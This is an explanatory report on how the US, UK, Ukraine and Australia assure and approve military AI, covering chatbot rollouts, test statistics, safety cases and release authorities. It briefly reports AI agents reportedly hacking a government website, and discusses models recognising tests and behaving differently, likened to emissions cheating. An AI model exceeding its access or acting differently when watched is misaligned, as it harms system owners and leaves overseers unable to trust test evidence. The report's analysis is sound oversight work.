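# Safety, Security and Accountability in National Military AI Programmes

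## What a large military AI programme consists of

Military artificial intelligence (AI) is software that armed forces use for work that would otherwise take human intelligence, such as recognising a tank in a photograph, summarising a report or steering a drone. They have tried out such software for decades, mostly in small projects with a few expert users. Since late 2025 several states have begun to introduce it across whole institutions. The United States offers AI chatbots to about three million service members, civilian staff and contractors, and the United Kingdom has committed more than £5 billion to autonomous systems over four years. In programmes of that size, someone has to decide how safe a system must be before people use it and who is accountable when it fails.

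The US Department of Defense (the Pentagon, which the current administration calls the Department of War) defines AI as any ability of machines to perform tasks that normally need human intelligence, according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 audit by the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which works for Congress. This definition is broad enough to include both a chatbot that writes memos and a drone that picks its own target, so asking whether "military AI" is safe raises several different questions.

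### Four kinds of military AI

For safety, it is more helpful to sort military AI systems by what happens when they go wrong, and especially by how much stands between a software mistake and the harm, than by what they are used for. This gives four kinds: office tools, decision-support systems, AI agents and autonomous weapons. *Pentagon AI User Base Hits 1.5M as Battlefield Integration Accelerates* (Smith, 2026) reports that Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, divides its AI into enterprise operations, intelligence and warfighting, which is a sensible way to organise a department.

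Office tools draft text, summarise documents, fill in forms and answer questions. MeriTalk's *Army AI Tools Cut Cyber Workloads, Help Recruiters Navigate Policy* describes a chatbot called Staff Sgt. Star, which US Army recruiters can ask which waiver an applicant needs. A wrong answer delays the applicant, and a recruiter who doubts it can look up the rule. Office tools usually fail by putting a false statement in a document or leaking sensitive material. Someone can normally check the output before it does damage, but an unchecked error in a fuel estimate can still strand a convoy.

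A decision-support system ranks, summarises or recommends while a person formally decides. Maven, which the Pentagon set up in 2017, identifies objects in imagery and video and points analysts to unusual activity. The British Army's ASGARD DECIDE combines intelligence, operational plans and target data for commanders, according to a minister's answer to Parliament, reported by UA.News in *UK Royal Air Force uses AI for electronic warfare*. When such a system is wrong, it can cause harm by misleading the person who decides, and a strike cannot be undone. An analysis in War on the Rocks, a defence-policy magazine, describes a US strike on a school during the Iran war. An algorithm reportedly identified the target, the data were allegedly out of date, and the people who were supposed to check did not catch the error. It is unclear how much the algorithm was to blame, since a human analyst with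 the same outdated records might well have made the same mistake.

AI agents are systems built on an AI model that carry out multi-step tasks with software tools and have some freedom to choose the steps. An agent can fail by taking a harmful action, such as deleting a file, cutting off a legitimate user or breaking into a system it had no permission to enter, possibly before anyone has read its output. The US Army's cyber command began building agents in April 2026 for a few jobs, such as data engineer, and now plans a full Cyber Protection Team of agents. Its commander, Lt. Gen. Christopher Eubank, said the work covers operating, defending and attacking networks, and that for now a human remains in the loop for all of it, according to MeriTalk's *Army Cyber Command Expands Use of AI Agents on Its Networks*.

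An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further human action. A failure in such a weapon can kill people directly. In July 2026 a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians, which War on the Rocks describes as reportedly the first documented case in Ukraine of civilian deaths from a weapon with no human involvement.

These categories describe uses, and the same software can move between them. A general-purpose language model that drafts travel forms can also summarise intelligence about a target. The US military reportedly used Claude, a commercial model from Anthropic, to support its action in Venezuela. Whether a drone swarm counts as an autonomous weapon depends on what its operators let it do on its own. Somebody therefore has to reclassify a system each time it is put to a new use, because a finding that a model is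 safe enough for memos is of very little help in judging whether it is safe for targeting.

### Safety and security

Safety concerns harm that a system causes without an attacker, while security concerns harm that an attacker causes through the system. If the records behind the school strike were out of date, the strike was a safety failure, and the remedy is fresher data and better checking. If an enemy had altered the records to make the school look like a barracks, the same children would have died, but the strike would have been a security failure, and the remedy would start with controlling who can change the records.

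Some cases do not fall clearly on either side of the line. Garrett Lee of Broadcom, which sells security software, gave a hypothetical example in November 2026, reported by MeriTalk. A military organisation gives an AI system its maintenance schedules, supply data, equipment readiness and deployment plans, each properly protected. Someone asks which units are likely to struggle over the next 60 days, and the system writes an assessment of the force's weak points that no single document contained. Nobody has attacked the system, and it has done what the user asked, but the new assessment is sensitive and may be on a network with too little protection for it.

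AI agents also blur the distinction between safety and security. In September 2026 the Australian prime minister disclosed that agents belonging to OpenAI had reportedly hacked an Australian government website. That is a security incident for the website's owners and, assuming nobody told the agents to do it, a safety failure for the developer. A military that runs agents on its own networks will need both safety and security specialists to examine the same incident.

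### The American programme

The US rollout centres on GenAI.mil, an online platform that the Pentagon opened in December 2025 to give its workforce commercial AI models. The first was a government version of Google's Gemini. OpenAI's ChatGPT and xAI's Grok were added on 31 August 2026, as Vincent (2026) reported in *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*. All three are cleared for Impact Level 5, which covers sensitive but unclassified data. Anthropic's Claude was also meant to be included, but the company and the Pentagon fell out over contractual limits on its use. Officials also intend to put frontier models (the most capable on the market) on secret and top-secret networks.

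Use of GenAI.mil has grown, but the figures need careful reading. The US Department of War's *GenAI.mil's Rapid Expansion Continues With OpenAI Partnership* reported that more than a million people had used the platform after two months. DefenseScoop (2026) reported that in June 2026 Michael said 1.5 million people out of 3.5 million were "using AI every day", compared with 80,000 AI users in December. *GenAI.mil attracts about half a million 'power users'* (Harper, 2026) reported that in September another senior official, James Mazol, said 1.7 million people out of three million had used the platform at all and about half a million used it nearly every day. Michael's "every day" figure was therefore probably the number of people who had ever logged on.

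In the same week, *GenAI.mil saw more than 2 million users in one week* (Graham, 2026) reported a weekly count higher than Mazol's total of 1.7 million, although a weekly count cannot exceed the number of people who have ever used the platform. The most likely explanation is that Mazol's total was out of date, since *Cameron Stanley* (Edwards, 2026) had reported the same figure in early July, though the two officials may also have counted users differently. The starting figure of 80,000 is no more certain. Mazol dated it to the start of the second Trump administration, in January 2025, and described those people as users of in-house models that predate GenAI.mil. All of these figures come from officials with an interest in showing rapid growth. The safest reading is that about half the workforce has tried the platform and several hundred thousand people depend on it daily.

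US military personnel use the chatbot mostly for office work. BGR's *The US Military Started Using An AI Chatbot* reports that users praised it for memos, slides and award packages, but some doubted it did more than an ordinary commercial product, and others worried about invented facts and data leaks.

GenAI.mil is only part of the programme. By February 2026 the Pentagon had reported 378 AI "use cases", meaning specific scenarios in which someone uses AI. The use cases that GAO examined included automatic target recognition. Harper reports that more than 100,000 personnel use the Maven Smart System, the software platform that grew out of the 2017 project.

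### The United Kingdom, Ukraine and Australia

*The Defence Investment Plan* (2026) sets out £298 billion of UK defence spending over four years, including more than £5 billion for autonomous systems and £1.8 billion for a Digital Targeting Web, a network to connect sensors, commanders and weapons. The items labelled as AI total £300 million, about 0.1% of the plan: £100 million for Taskforce RAID, £100 million for a decision-support programme called Project FRONTIER, £80 million for land command software and £20 million for underwater surveillance. Most British military AI will be built into ships, aircraft and targeting networks, so an overseer who follows only the AI budget would miss it.

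Taskforce RAID (Rapid AI Delivery) is the part of the programme meant to deliver AI quickly. The UK government's *New taskforce to put AI on the UK's frontline* describes it as reporting directly to the Chief of the Defence Staff, the head of the armed forces, and having exemptions from standard financial and procedural controls. On 2 December 2026 the government named the first two winners of a £180 million scheme for British AI firms. Arondite received £3.1 million for software that lets the armed forces swap AI models without replacing the underlying systems, according to the UK Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs*. Doubleword received a £2 million contract for cheaper computing across government.

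Ukraine has data from a current war, which neither of the larger programmes can obtain at home. Its Avengers AI Labs hold drone imagery and video with more than six million detections of tanks, artillery, infantry and other objects, which developers use to train and evaluate models. Britain is the first foreign partner with access, and up to 12 British companies will be able to use the data to develop drone swarms, according to the UK Ministry of Defence's *British companies to access prized Ukraine data to develop AI drone swarms*.

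Australia is at an earlier stage. Chris Crozier, about 12 weeks into his post as the defence department's chief AI officer, told a parliamentary committee of an "absolute acceleration" in adoption, iTnews reported in *Defence declares "absolute acceleration" in its AI adoption*. He and colleagues had interviewed more than 60 people using AI in the department, which suggests that its central staff did not previously know about all of this work. The department relies on Australia's signals intelligence agency to arrange access to frontier models.

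### The main offices

The Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office leads the adoption of AI and sets policy for its responsible use, and the armed services and defence agencies carry out that policy. The office previously reported directly to the deputy secretary, but since August 2025 it has reported to Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering.

The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation, a Pentagon post that Congress created in 1983, oversees trials of major systems under realistic conditions and reports the results to the secretary and Congress.

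The UK Ministry of Defence runs the British armed forces and buys their equipment. Each of its component organisations has nominated a Responsible AI Senior Officer to make sure the right processes exist, according to the ministry's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025).

### When a trial becomes a rollout

A rollout gives a system to the whole workforce for any use they find for it, whereas a trial is temporary and gives it to a limited group, under observation, for a known task. GenAI.mil was a rollout from the start. Pete Hegseth, the secretary, announced by email that it was already on the desktops of all military personnel, civilians and contractors, and there were posters around the Pentagon confirming that it was legitimate, according to an account on the website of Joint Base San Antonio. Fortune (2026), drawing on DefenseScoop's reporting, described the launch as hasty. Britain is also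 moving towards a rollout. In June 2026 its defence leaders promised to encourage all personnel to use AI and to write AI objectives for every civil servant, in the UK Ministry of Defence's *Putting Artificial Intelligence (AI) at the heart of UK Defence* (2026).

The most obvious change is that there are more mistakes. If one answer in 10,000 contains a serious error and each user asks five questions a day, a trial with 200 users would produce about one serious error every ten days. Half a million users would get 250 a day.

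When headquarters share a model, their mistakes also stop being independent. If three headquarters check the same supply estimate separately, and each has a one in ten chance of missing a certain error, all three will miss it one time in a thousand (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If they all accept the answer of a single model that misses the error equally often, all three will miss it one time in ten. Offering three models instead of one helps, but by less than this calculation suggests if the models tend to go wrong on the same questions. A common platform also lets its managers correct a known fault for every user in a single update, which nobody could do for separate tools that units had built themselves.

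A large rollout also changes who uses the tools. According to Michael, before GenAI.mil it was unclear where to find AI tools and what the rules allowed, so most people who used them had sought them out. His argument for the rollout is that this confusion was holding everyone else back, and he may be right. But people who seek out a new tool tend to know something about its weaknesses, so a trial with them is little evidence of how a clerk or platoon commander would use a tool that was put on their desktop without their asking.

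People then start using the tools for work that nobody tested them for. By June 2026 Pentagon officials were boasting of using GenAI.mil to write reports to Congress, according to the headline of Hale (2026), *Pentagon officials boast of using AI to generate Congress reports*. Users also build their own agents on the platform. A senior official counted 100,000 of them in April, and the US Department of War has since spoken of hundreds of thousands. The official count of use cases is 378. The two figures measure different things, and many of the agents are surely trivial, but no central office can have examined each of them before someone relied on it. At the Army's cyber command, by contrast, staff check the agents' work daily and decide task by task what an agent may do alone. That takes a great deal of supervision, and it is hard to see how the department could do the same for a workforce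 of three million.

Finally, a rollout is hard to reverse. An organisation can easily end a trial that goes badly, but after a rollout it has to weigh a bad result against the disruption to everything that now depends on the system. MeriTalk reported that a task force at Fort Campbell, Kentucky, built an agent that cut a cyber job from 100 hours to 15. Once the soldiers have filled the other 85 hours with new duties, switching the agent off would mean finding those hours again, and perhaps finding someone who remembers how to do the job by hand. Arondite's contract for interchangeable models would make it easier to replace one supplier's faulty model, but it would not help a unit that can no longer work without any model.

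## What assurance is and how much testing can prove

Assurance is justified confidence that a system will behave acceptably in a stated use, and it has to rest on evidence that other people can check. *Test and Evaluation of AI Enabled Capabilities* (2024), from the Pentagon's Chief Digital and AI Office (CDAO), similarly describes the office's mission as giving "justified confidence" that AI systems meet their requirements. It lists taxpayers and allied countries among those who need that confidence. Taxpayers cannot test a targeting system themselves, so they need more than an engineer's belief that it works.

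People often mistake compliance and certification for assurance. Compliance means following a rule, and certification is an authority's formal statement that a system meets a standard. Each is only as good as the rule or standard behind it. The chatbots on GenAI.mil have clearance for Impact Level 5, which is a reason to think they can hold sensitive data safely, but not that their fuel estimates are right.

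Trust is a user's willingness to rely on a system, and people can trust a system for bad reasons, such as the high confidence it reports. In 2021 the US Air Force tested an experimental target-recognition program. The program had been trained on data from a sensor looking for a single missile, and it performed well until the viewing angle changed, according to *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. It was then right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. "It was confidently wrong," Maj. Gen. Daniel Simpson said, in a remark later quoted by Air Force Times. An operator who relied on the reported confidence would have accepted wrong answers about three times out of four.

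GAO reports that the Pentagon's 2022 plan for responsible AI treats trust as a way to overcome hesitancy and speed up adoption. That makes sense when a system deserves trust. But assurance done honestly will sometimes show that a system does not, and it should then slow adoption.

### Verification, validation and operational testing

Verification checks whether a system meets its specification, while validation checks whether it suits its intended use. A system can easily pass one and fail the other. Katrina Manson, a Bloomberg reporter who wrote a book about Project Maven, told The Wire China that when the US military began using Maven's algorithms to help Ukraine, they could not distinguish a working tank from one with its turret blown off. A program that labels a burnt-out hull as a tank arguably meets the specification for a tank detector, so verification would find nothing wrong. But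 a commander deciding whether to fire again needs to know whether the tank still works, and validation should reveal that the program cannot determine this.

In operational testing, ordinary users run the system in realistic conditions. The US Department of War uses it to assess whether an AI system is effective, suitable for the people who will run it, and able to survive in its operating environment. Manson gives the example of some naval drones that have only one camera, so a drop of sea spray on the lens can interrupt the tracking of a target. Testing the algorithm on clean stored video would never reveal this problem, but a day at sea probably would. One remedy is to add a second lens, which requires no change to the AI.

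Operational trials are expensive, so there are usually few of them. They are good at exposing problems that happen often in realistic settings, like the spray, but a dozen trials at sea can reveal very little about a failure that happens once in 10,000 uses.

### The safety case

A safety case combines test results with everything else that bears on whether a system is safe. Defence Standard 00-56, the British military's standard for safety management, defines it as an organised argument, backed by evidence, which makes a "compelling, comprehensible and valid case" for the system's safety. Under the definition, as worded in the UK Ministry of Defence's glossary entry *Safety Case*, the case holds only for a given application in a given operating environment. A safety case therefore has four parts: a claim, an argument, the evidence and the stated conditions.

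Suppose the US Army wanted a safety case for Staff Sgt. Star, the chatbot that tells recruiters which waiver an applicant needs. The claim might be that the chatbot will not lead the Army to turn away eligible applicants more often than recruiters already do. The argument might be that the chatbot is usually right and that recruiters look up the rule before they reject anyone. For evidence, the Army could offer the chatbot's score on 500 past cases and records of how often recruiters looked up the rule. The stated conditions would include that the current regulations still apply and that recruiters are trained. If recruiters get used to the chatbot and stop looking up the rule, the argument fails even though the software has not changed.

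A safety case therefore has to explain why good test results support the claim, as well as present them. For this reason, the UK government's manual on safety cases for military aircraft stresses that the argument comes first. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Case and Safety Case Report* (2024) also asks for evidence that a test report would normally leave out. The project has to show that the safety requirements were the right ones, that the people in key roles were competent, and that the remaining risks are tolerable and "as low as reasonably practicable", meaning that the cost of reducing them further would far outweigh the benefit.

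The ministry wants the size of a safety case to match the complexity and risk of the system. A few pages can be enough, and that is probably about right for a tool that drafts memos. The ministry also wants a safety case report, which summarises the case, before user trials begin, because at that stage the instructions may be incomplete and the users only partly trained.

### Moving an image-recognition tool from desert to snow

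Machine learning makes the argument harder to construct. In ordinary software, programmers write the rules, and a reviewer can read them. In machine learning, a program works out its own rules from a large number of examples. Hawkins, Paterson and colleagues (2021), in *Guidance on the Assurance of Machine Learning in Autonomous Systems (AMLAS)*, set out a method from the University of York for building a safety case around a component of this kind. It has six stages:

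1. **Scoping.** The team works out what the component has to do for the whole system to be safe.
2. **Requirements.** It turns that into things it can measure, such as finding a person in an image at least 93% of the time.
3. **Data.** It collects examples and checks that they suit the intended use.
4. **Learning.** It trains the model.
5. **Verification.** It tests the model on a separate set of data.
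6. **Deployment.** It puts the model into the real system and tests it there.

Each stage contributes a piece of the argument, and a bad result at one stage can send the team back to an earlier one. *Ergo, SMIRK is Safe* (2022) applies the method to a component that detects pedestrians for a car's emergency brake. The process calls for 34 pieces of safety evidence for that one component.

A tool trained to find tanks in drone footage of deserts might have a good AMLAS safety case, but a commander might want to use it in a winter campaign. The table shows how this change in conditions would affect the safety case's claims.

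| Stage | Claim in the desert safety case | After the move to snow |
|---|---|---|
| Scoping | An analyst checks every vehicle that the tool flags | Still true, but nobody checks the tanks that it misses |
| Requirements | Finding 90% of tanks is good enough | Someone has to argue this again for the new campaign |
| Data | The training images match the place of use | False |
| Learning | The developers trained the model competently | Still true |
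| Verification | The tool found 90% of tanks in images it had not seen before | Still true of deserts, and no guide to snow |
| Deployment | The tool works with the drone's camera and computer | Needs new tests for glare, ice and cold |

The safety case fails even though only the data claim has become plainly false and the desert test results are all still correct. Its top claim was that the tool is safe in a given environment, and without the data claim, nothing connects those results to the new environment.

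Hawkins and colleagues require data to be relevant, complete, accurate and balanced. After the move to snow, the data are no longer relevant, because the images don't resemble what the camera will see, or complete, because they leave out a condition the tool will meet. Adding a few snowy pictures would not be enough, because the data would still be unbalanced. Suppose the tool finds 90% of tanks on sand and 30% in snow, and 2% of the test images show snow. Its average score is then 88.8% (0.98 × 90 + 0.02 × 30), almost as high as before. Hawkins and colleagues cite a real example of poor balance, a DeepMind model for predicting kidney failure that had impressive results but had learned from data in which 93.6% of the patients were men.

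Labels, the notes that tell the program what each picture shows, stay accurate after the move if they were accurate to begin with. According to Manson, Maven's managers first used volunteers from the armed services to label imagery, and some got so fed up that they scrawled expletives on it. Careful labelling can reduce errors. Hawkins and colleagues describe a medical model that made 30% fewer errors after three eye specialists settled its labels by adjudication instead of majority vote.

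The requirement to find 90% of tanks also leaves out false alarms. Suppose a drone films 10,000 objects, ten of them tanks, and the tool finds 90% of the tanks but also flags 1% of everything else. It will flag nine tanks and about 100 other things, so only about one alert in twelve will be a tank. Some mistakes also matter much more than others, which a single accuracy figure doesn't show. Mistaking an army truck for a tank may waste a missile, whereas mistaking an ambulance for one could kill patients.

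Something close to this imaginary move happened to Maven. Its algorithms had become good enough in desert conditions, Manson told The Wire China, but in the green landscape of the Philippines their accuracy fell to 30% or lower. In Ukraine in 2022 they could not recognise objects in snow, and detection scores fell to between 10% and 30%. The Kyiv Independent, citing Bloomberg, reports that soldiers correctly identified a tank 84% of the time and Maven about 60%, or 30% in snow. These percentages do not account for false alarms or for Maven's main advantage, that it can search far more ground than any soldier. Still, they suggest that a unit that replaced its human analysts with Maven that winter would have missed many tanks.

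The Americans responded by collecting satellite images of the Russian tanks lined up on the road to Kyiv and having their suppliers retrain the algorithms on those images. In the podcast interview *Inside the Pentagon's AI War Machine* (Bateman and Manson, 2026), Manson describes retraining overnight. She told The Wire China that the scores came back up but "that took time", so one night's work was presumably not enough. Tanks queued on an open road are also about the easiest to find, so success with them would be fairly weak evidence that the algorithm could find tanks scattered under trees.

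A more cautious response would be to keep the tool but forbid its use in snow. The UK Ministry of Defence allows projects to go ahead with such caveats, but it tells the person in charge to consider how to inform users of the limit, how to enforce it, and whether several limits might interact. The ministry also warns against rushing these decisions to meet a milestone. A unit under attack in snow, with no other tool available, may well ignore the ban.

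### What a run of clean tests proves

Even when tests match the conditions of use, they support only limited claims about rare failures. Suppose testers run *n* independent trials and see no failures. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound on the failure rate is the value of *p* at which this chance falls to 5%, and any higher rate would make the result even less likely. Because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, the bound is roughly 3/*n* for large *n*.

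If a system completes 299 trials without a failure, testers can say with 95% confidence that its failure rate is below 1%. To say that it is below 1 in 10,000, they need about 30,000 trials without a failure. If one trial fails, the 1% claim requires 473 trials instead of 299. The true failure rate may be far below these limits, but testers cannot establish that from the tests alone.

At that rate, a military chatbot that receives 10 million prompts a week (an illustrative figure) would still fail 1,000 times a week. To show that it fails less than once a week, testers would need about 30 million trials without a failure, as many prompts as it receives in three weeks. Checking the answers at one minute each would take 500,000 hours, or about a year's work for 250 people, and by then the supplier would probably have replaced the model.

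Testers can use another AI model to check the results, which is much cheaper. But if the checking model catches only 80% of failures, the bound on the failure rate rises from 3/*n* to 3.75/*n*. If it also has the same blind spots as the model under test, it may miss some kinds of failure every time.

The calculation also depends on two assumptions that tend to fail in war. The first is that the trials are independent, but 299 frames from one minute of drone video are closer to a single trial, because whatever confuses the detector in one frame will probably confuse it in the next. The second is that the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet in use, which is no longer true when the system moves from sand to snow.

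Random trials, however many, do not protect against an enemy who deliberately chooses inputs that make the system fail. Suppose a certain pattern of paint makes a detector miss a vehicle, and one vehicle in a million happens to have this pattern. A test with 30,000 vehicles would almost certainly include no vehicle with the pattern, and the testers would correctly report a failure rate below 1 in 10,000. If the enemy discovers the pattern and paints it on every tank, the detector will miss all of them. Testers therefore have to search for weak points themselves, as the enemy would.

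The Pentagon's own test specialists accept much of this. The Department of Defense's *Developmental Test and Evaluation of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Systems Guidebook* (2025), which covers testing during development, concludes that comprehensive testing is no longer feasible for many AI components. It contrasts them with aircraft, which testers fly at a few speeds and heights to estimate how they behave in between. This works because an aircraft's behaviour mostly changes smoothly, and testers can use physics to predict where it will not, such as near the speed of sound. With machine learning, a tiny change in the input can produce a completely different output, and usually no theory predicts where this will happen. Weak points can turn up anywhere within the normal range of use, not just at its edges.

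The guidebook recommends measuring average and worst-case performance separately. Standard statistical test plans may be adequate for the average. To find the worst cases, it recommends red-teaming, in which testers attack the system and use the result of each attempt to choose the next. It also suggests formal methods, which are mathematical proofs about a program's behaviour and can sometimes set an upper bound on the size of a trained model's errors. Any fault that red-teaming finds is certainly there, but if it finds none, the system may be sound or the red team may not have been good enough, and there is no equivalent of 3/*n* for judging which is more likely.

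### Why general-purpose language models are harder to assure

A tank detector has a single job, which is to label pictures, and a person can usually say whether a label is right. A general-purpose language model such as Gemini or ChatGPT will attempt almost anything a user types, so nobody can list its uses in advance. Testers also cannot try every possible input. A vocabulary of 2,000 words allows about 10³³ sequences of ten words, and although most of those are nonsense, the sensible ones are still far too many to test.

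Testers also have no full specification to verify against. "Summarise this intelligence report" has many acceptable answers, and two experienced officers may disagree about whether leaving out a detail counts as a failure. Until they agree, testers cannot count failures, so they cannot use the 3/*n* calculation. Even the developers may not know everything the model can do. The Department of Defense guidebook notes that ChatGPT's ability to write computer programs somewhat surprised its makers, and it concludes that testers may have to find out which other tasks a model does reliably, as well as how well it does the intended task.

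AMLAS is of limited help here. It is meant mainly for systems that learn from labelled examples before anyone uses them, particularly those that sort things into categories. Its advice on requirements and data may carry over to other kinds of machine learning, but a team could hardly show that a chatbot's training data are relevant and complete for a use nobody has thought of yet.

Language models may also behave differently when they detect a test. Developers have reported models writing in their reasoning that a scenario looked artificial. Volkswagen programmed its diesel cars to run cleanly when the software recognised an emissions test, so the official results were accurate for the test but not for the road. Training that rewards good behaviour in test-like situations might produce the same pattern in a language model without anyone intending to deceive. This hardly matters for a tool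 that drafts memos, but it matters a good deal for an agent with access to a military network, because 30,000 clean trials in an obvious test environment would then be evidence only of how the agent behaves in such environments. Testers can reduce the problem by using records of real tasks, but they can never be sure they have removed every clue.

The most promising response to these difficulties is to make narrower claims. Nobody can show that a chatbot is safe for everything, but a unit might be able to show that it is safe for answering questions about travel rules, if the chatbot quotes the rule each time and a clerk reads the quotation. A unit can also base the safety claim on something other than the model. If an agent's account has no permission to delete files, the agent cannot delete them, whatever its reasoning. The permission system is ordinary software that follows written rules,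 and according to the guidebook, standard software testing works perfectly well for such programs. A safety case for an agent should therefore rely on these barriers as much as possible, rather than on the model's good behaviour. Barriers do not protect against a misleading summary, though, because the harm comes from the text itself and a chatbot must have permission to write text.

### US test guidance for generative AI

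American guidance on how to test these models is thin. The guidebook describes the testing of generative AI, meaning AI that produces text or images, as "still in its infancy" and leaves most of the subject to later editions. The guidebook is also only advice. *Early and Developmental Test and Evaluation of AI-Enabled Systems* (Jordan and Sparrow, 2025) places guidebooks below the department's instructions and manuals, which set out what is required. The CDAO has published a toolkit to help the armed services and defence agencies deal with the risks of generative AI (*GenAI Toolkit Operationalizes Guidelines & Guardrails Memo*, 2024).

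In section 1533 of the defence authorisation act for 2026, Congress told the Pentagon to take a more systematic approach by setting up a team to assess AI models and writing an assessment framework for the whole department. According to Lawfare, the framework must include testing procedures, security requirements and compliance with ethical principles. The team is due by June 2026 and the framework by June 2027, according to AI Law Wiki's *NDAA FY2026 AI Provisions*, an unofficial source. The department then has until 2028 to assess its major AI systems, according to AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1533* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws. The act became law in December 2025, the same month GenAI.mil opened. If these dates hold, the Pentagon's workforce will have used the platform for about 18 months before the department has a common standard for judging the models on it.

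The rules for operational testing are changing too. The Director of Operational Test and Evaluation (DOT&E) says it issued a new policy with five manuals in December 2024. In its *2025 Annual Report* (2025), the office promised to re-examine and overhaul its policy, guidance and manuals. It wants to use evidence from a system's whole life, including the contractor's own tests and the use of early versions in the field. This would give testers far more data than a few formal trials, which they badly need for rare failures. But contractors have an interest in good results. Early use in the field gives realistic evidence because real users are exposed to the risk, so somebody still has to decide beforehand that the early version is safe enough to give them.

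### Whether safety cases invite confirmation bias

Many safety engineers distrust the safety case itself. Nancy Leveson of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology argued in 2011 that safety cases encourage confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports what one already believes. A team writing a safety case sets out to support the conclusion that a system is safe, and people in that position tend to find favourable evidence and explain away the rest. The team also usually works for someone who wants the system in service. By this argument, the finished document is likely to be persuasive whether or not the system is safe. Critics often point to the Royal Air Force's Nimrod, whose safety case missed the fire hazard that destroyed one of the aircraft over Afghanistan in 2006. Leveson proposes that engineers try to show that the system is unsafe.

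The desert tool shows how this could happen without any dishonesty. A team trying to confirm that the tool worked would test it on new desert images and report a score of 90%. A team told to make it fail would very likely ask early on how it performs when the ground is a different colour.

Defenders of safety cases reply that an engineer who fills in a checklist or chooses which tests to run can be just as biased, and leaves less reasoning for a sceptic to examine. A safety case puts the reasoning on paper, so a reviewer can see that the whole argument depends on the training images matching the place of use, and can ask to see those images. This is a good reply as long as someone competent reads the case looking for faults. If nobody does, a thorough document probably makes matters worse, because a case with 34 pieces of evidence looks as if it has been checked.

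Another reply is that regulators cannot yet replace the argument with a fixed list of tests that every system must pass. Such lists work for technologies whose ways of failing are well understood, but nobody knows what a list for machine learning should contain, which is the point of the guidebook's comparison with the speed of sound. Having to argue from the particular system and its use is therefore an advantage. The same ignorance also weakens the arguments, so a safety case for a language model should state which uses the evidence does not cover.

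There is little direct evidence on whether safety cases make systems safer than the alternatives, so the dispute rests mostly on individual accidents and general knowledge about bias. In practice the two sides disagree little. The British definition allows a team to include its best attempts to prove the system unsafe, and a case that includes serious attempts is much more convincing than one without them. *Assurance Case Guidance*, from the SCSC, a British association of safety engineers, includes a paper on ways to avoid bias, among them changes to an organisation's culture.

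The simplest protection is a reviewer who gains nothing from a favourable review. The UK Ministry of Defence tells projects to arrange for independent experts to review their safety documents "where necessary". Each project records these arrangements in its own safety plan, so the people who most want the system approved have a say in whether an outsider reviews the documents.

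## Who decides that a system is safe enough to use

Once a safety case is written, a person or body called the release authority has to read it and decide whether the system goes into service. For a weapon, this may be a panel of senior officials, and for a chatbot, it may be whoever accepts the security risk of running it on a military network.

A release authority accepts residual risk, the risk that remains after the safeguards. Suppose testers find that a drone attacks the wrong vehicle about once in 500 missions. Whether that is tolerable depends on what the missions achieve, what the alternative would be and who is likely to be in the wrong vehicle. Testers establish how large the risk is, but they have no special expertise in these questions. Someone with authority over the mission, who will have to explain the decision later, should decide whether to take the risk.

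A waiver is a formal decision to let a system go ahead without meeting a requirement. A proper waiver records that a named person knew about the gap and accepted it, which is better than ignoring the requirement or overstating the evidence that the system meets it.

### What makes an assessor independent

An assessor is independent if the people who want a system in service cannot pressure the assessor into approving it. A programme manager can decide the assessor's next promotion if the assessor works for them, shorten the assessment if the programme pays for it, and withhold unfavourable data if they control access to it. The assessor therefore needs a separate reporting line, its own budget and direct access to the test data, including the failures.

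An assessor may not need the power to stop a system. DOT&E, the Pentagon's operational test office, has no general veto. It approves the operational test plans for major programmes, but the defence secretary can still field a weapon it has criticised. Much of its influence comes from Congress also reading its reports. An assessor with a veto would be harder to ignore, but it would also take over the decision whether a risk is worth running. It would probably be too cautious, because people would blame it for accidents but rarely for delays. For most systems, advice is probably enough, provided the release authority must answer it in writing and someone outside the chain of command can read the exchange.

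### Approval levels in the United Kingdom

The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), usually known as JSP 936, sets the rules for nearly all British military AI. Each use of AI gets an "ethical risk" rating, which combines how bad the harm could be with how likely it is. "Ethical" here includes reliability and security. The rating determines who must approve the project.

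| Residual risk | Who must approve |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The second permanent under secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally a minister |
| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committees that approve military requirements and investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

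These approvals are in addition to the ministry's ordinary safety rules. If a system moves to another organisation, for instance from developers to a front-line command, the receiving organisation's Responsible AI Senior Officer must understand and accept the risk. Each year, every organisation's board sends the second permanent under secretary a statement of assurance, with evidence that auditors can check.

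The scheme's main weakness is that it rates risk on the assumption that safeguards are "in place and working as intended". Suppose an Army team builds a tool that recommends targets, one recommendation in 100 is wrong, and an analyst checks them all. If the analyst catches 95% of the errors, one recommendation in 2,000 is an error that gets through. The team might rate that risk as moderate, which would let the Army approve the tool itself. If tired analysts catch only half the errors, one recommendation in 200 is an error that gets through, and the decision might belong with the ministry's top officials. The team's assumption about the analysts can therefore affect who approves the tool, and the team has an incentive to be optimistic.

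JSP 936 singles out AI used in applying force, and novel or contentious uses, for referral to the ministry's AI policy unit. On the most natural reading, though, the duty to refer a project applies only if its risk rating is already high, so a project whose risk was wrongly rated low would not have to be referred.

Independent assessors could catch problems, but the UK Ministry of Defence doesn't require them. JSP 936 uses "must" for obligations and "should" for good practice, and it uses "should" for independent ethics checks on large or risky projects. The Responsible AI Senior Officer belongs to the organisation whose projects need checking, and the ministry's leaders have promised AI objectives for all its civil servants. These officers' position gives them little protection, so the scheme depends on their being stubborn enough to ask hard questions, as some no doubt will be.

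JSP 936 requires a system that behaves outside acceptable limits to be taken out of use until someone reviews it at the appropriate level, but it does not name anyone who may order the withdrawal. Teams can also depart from requirements they cannot meet if they assess and manage the extra risk. The directive calls this "tailoring". It is in effect a waiver, and the directive does not reserve it for a senior official.

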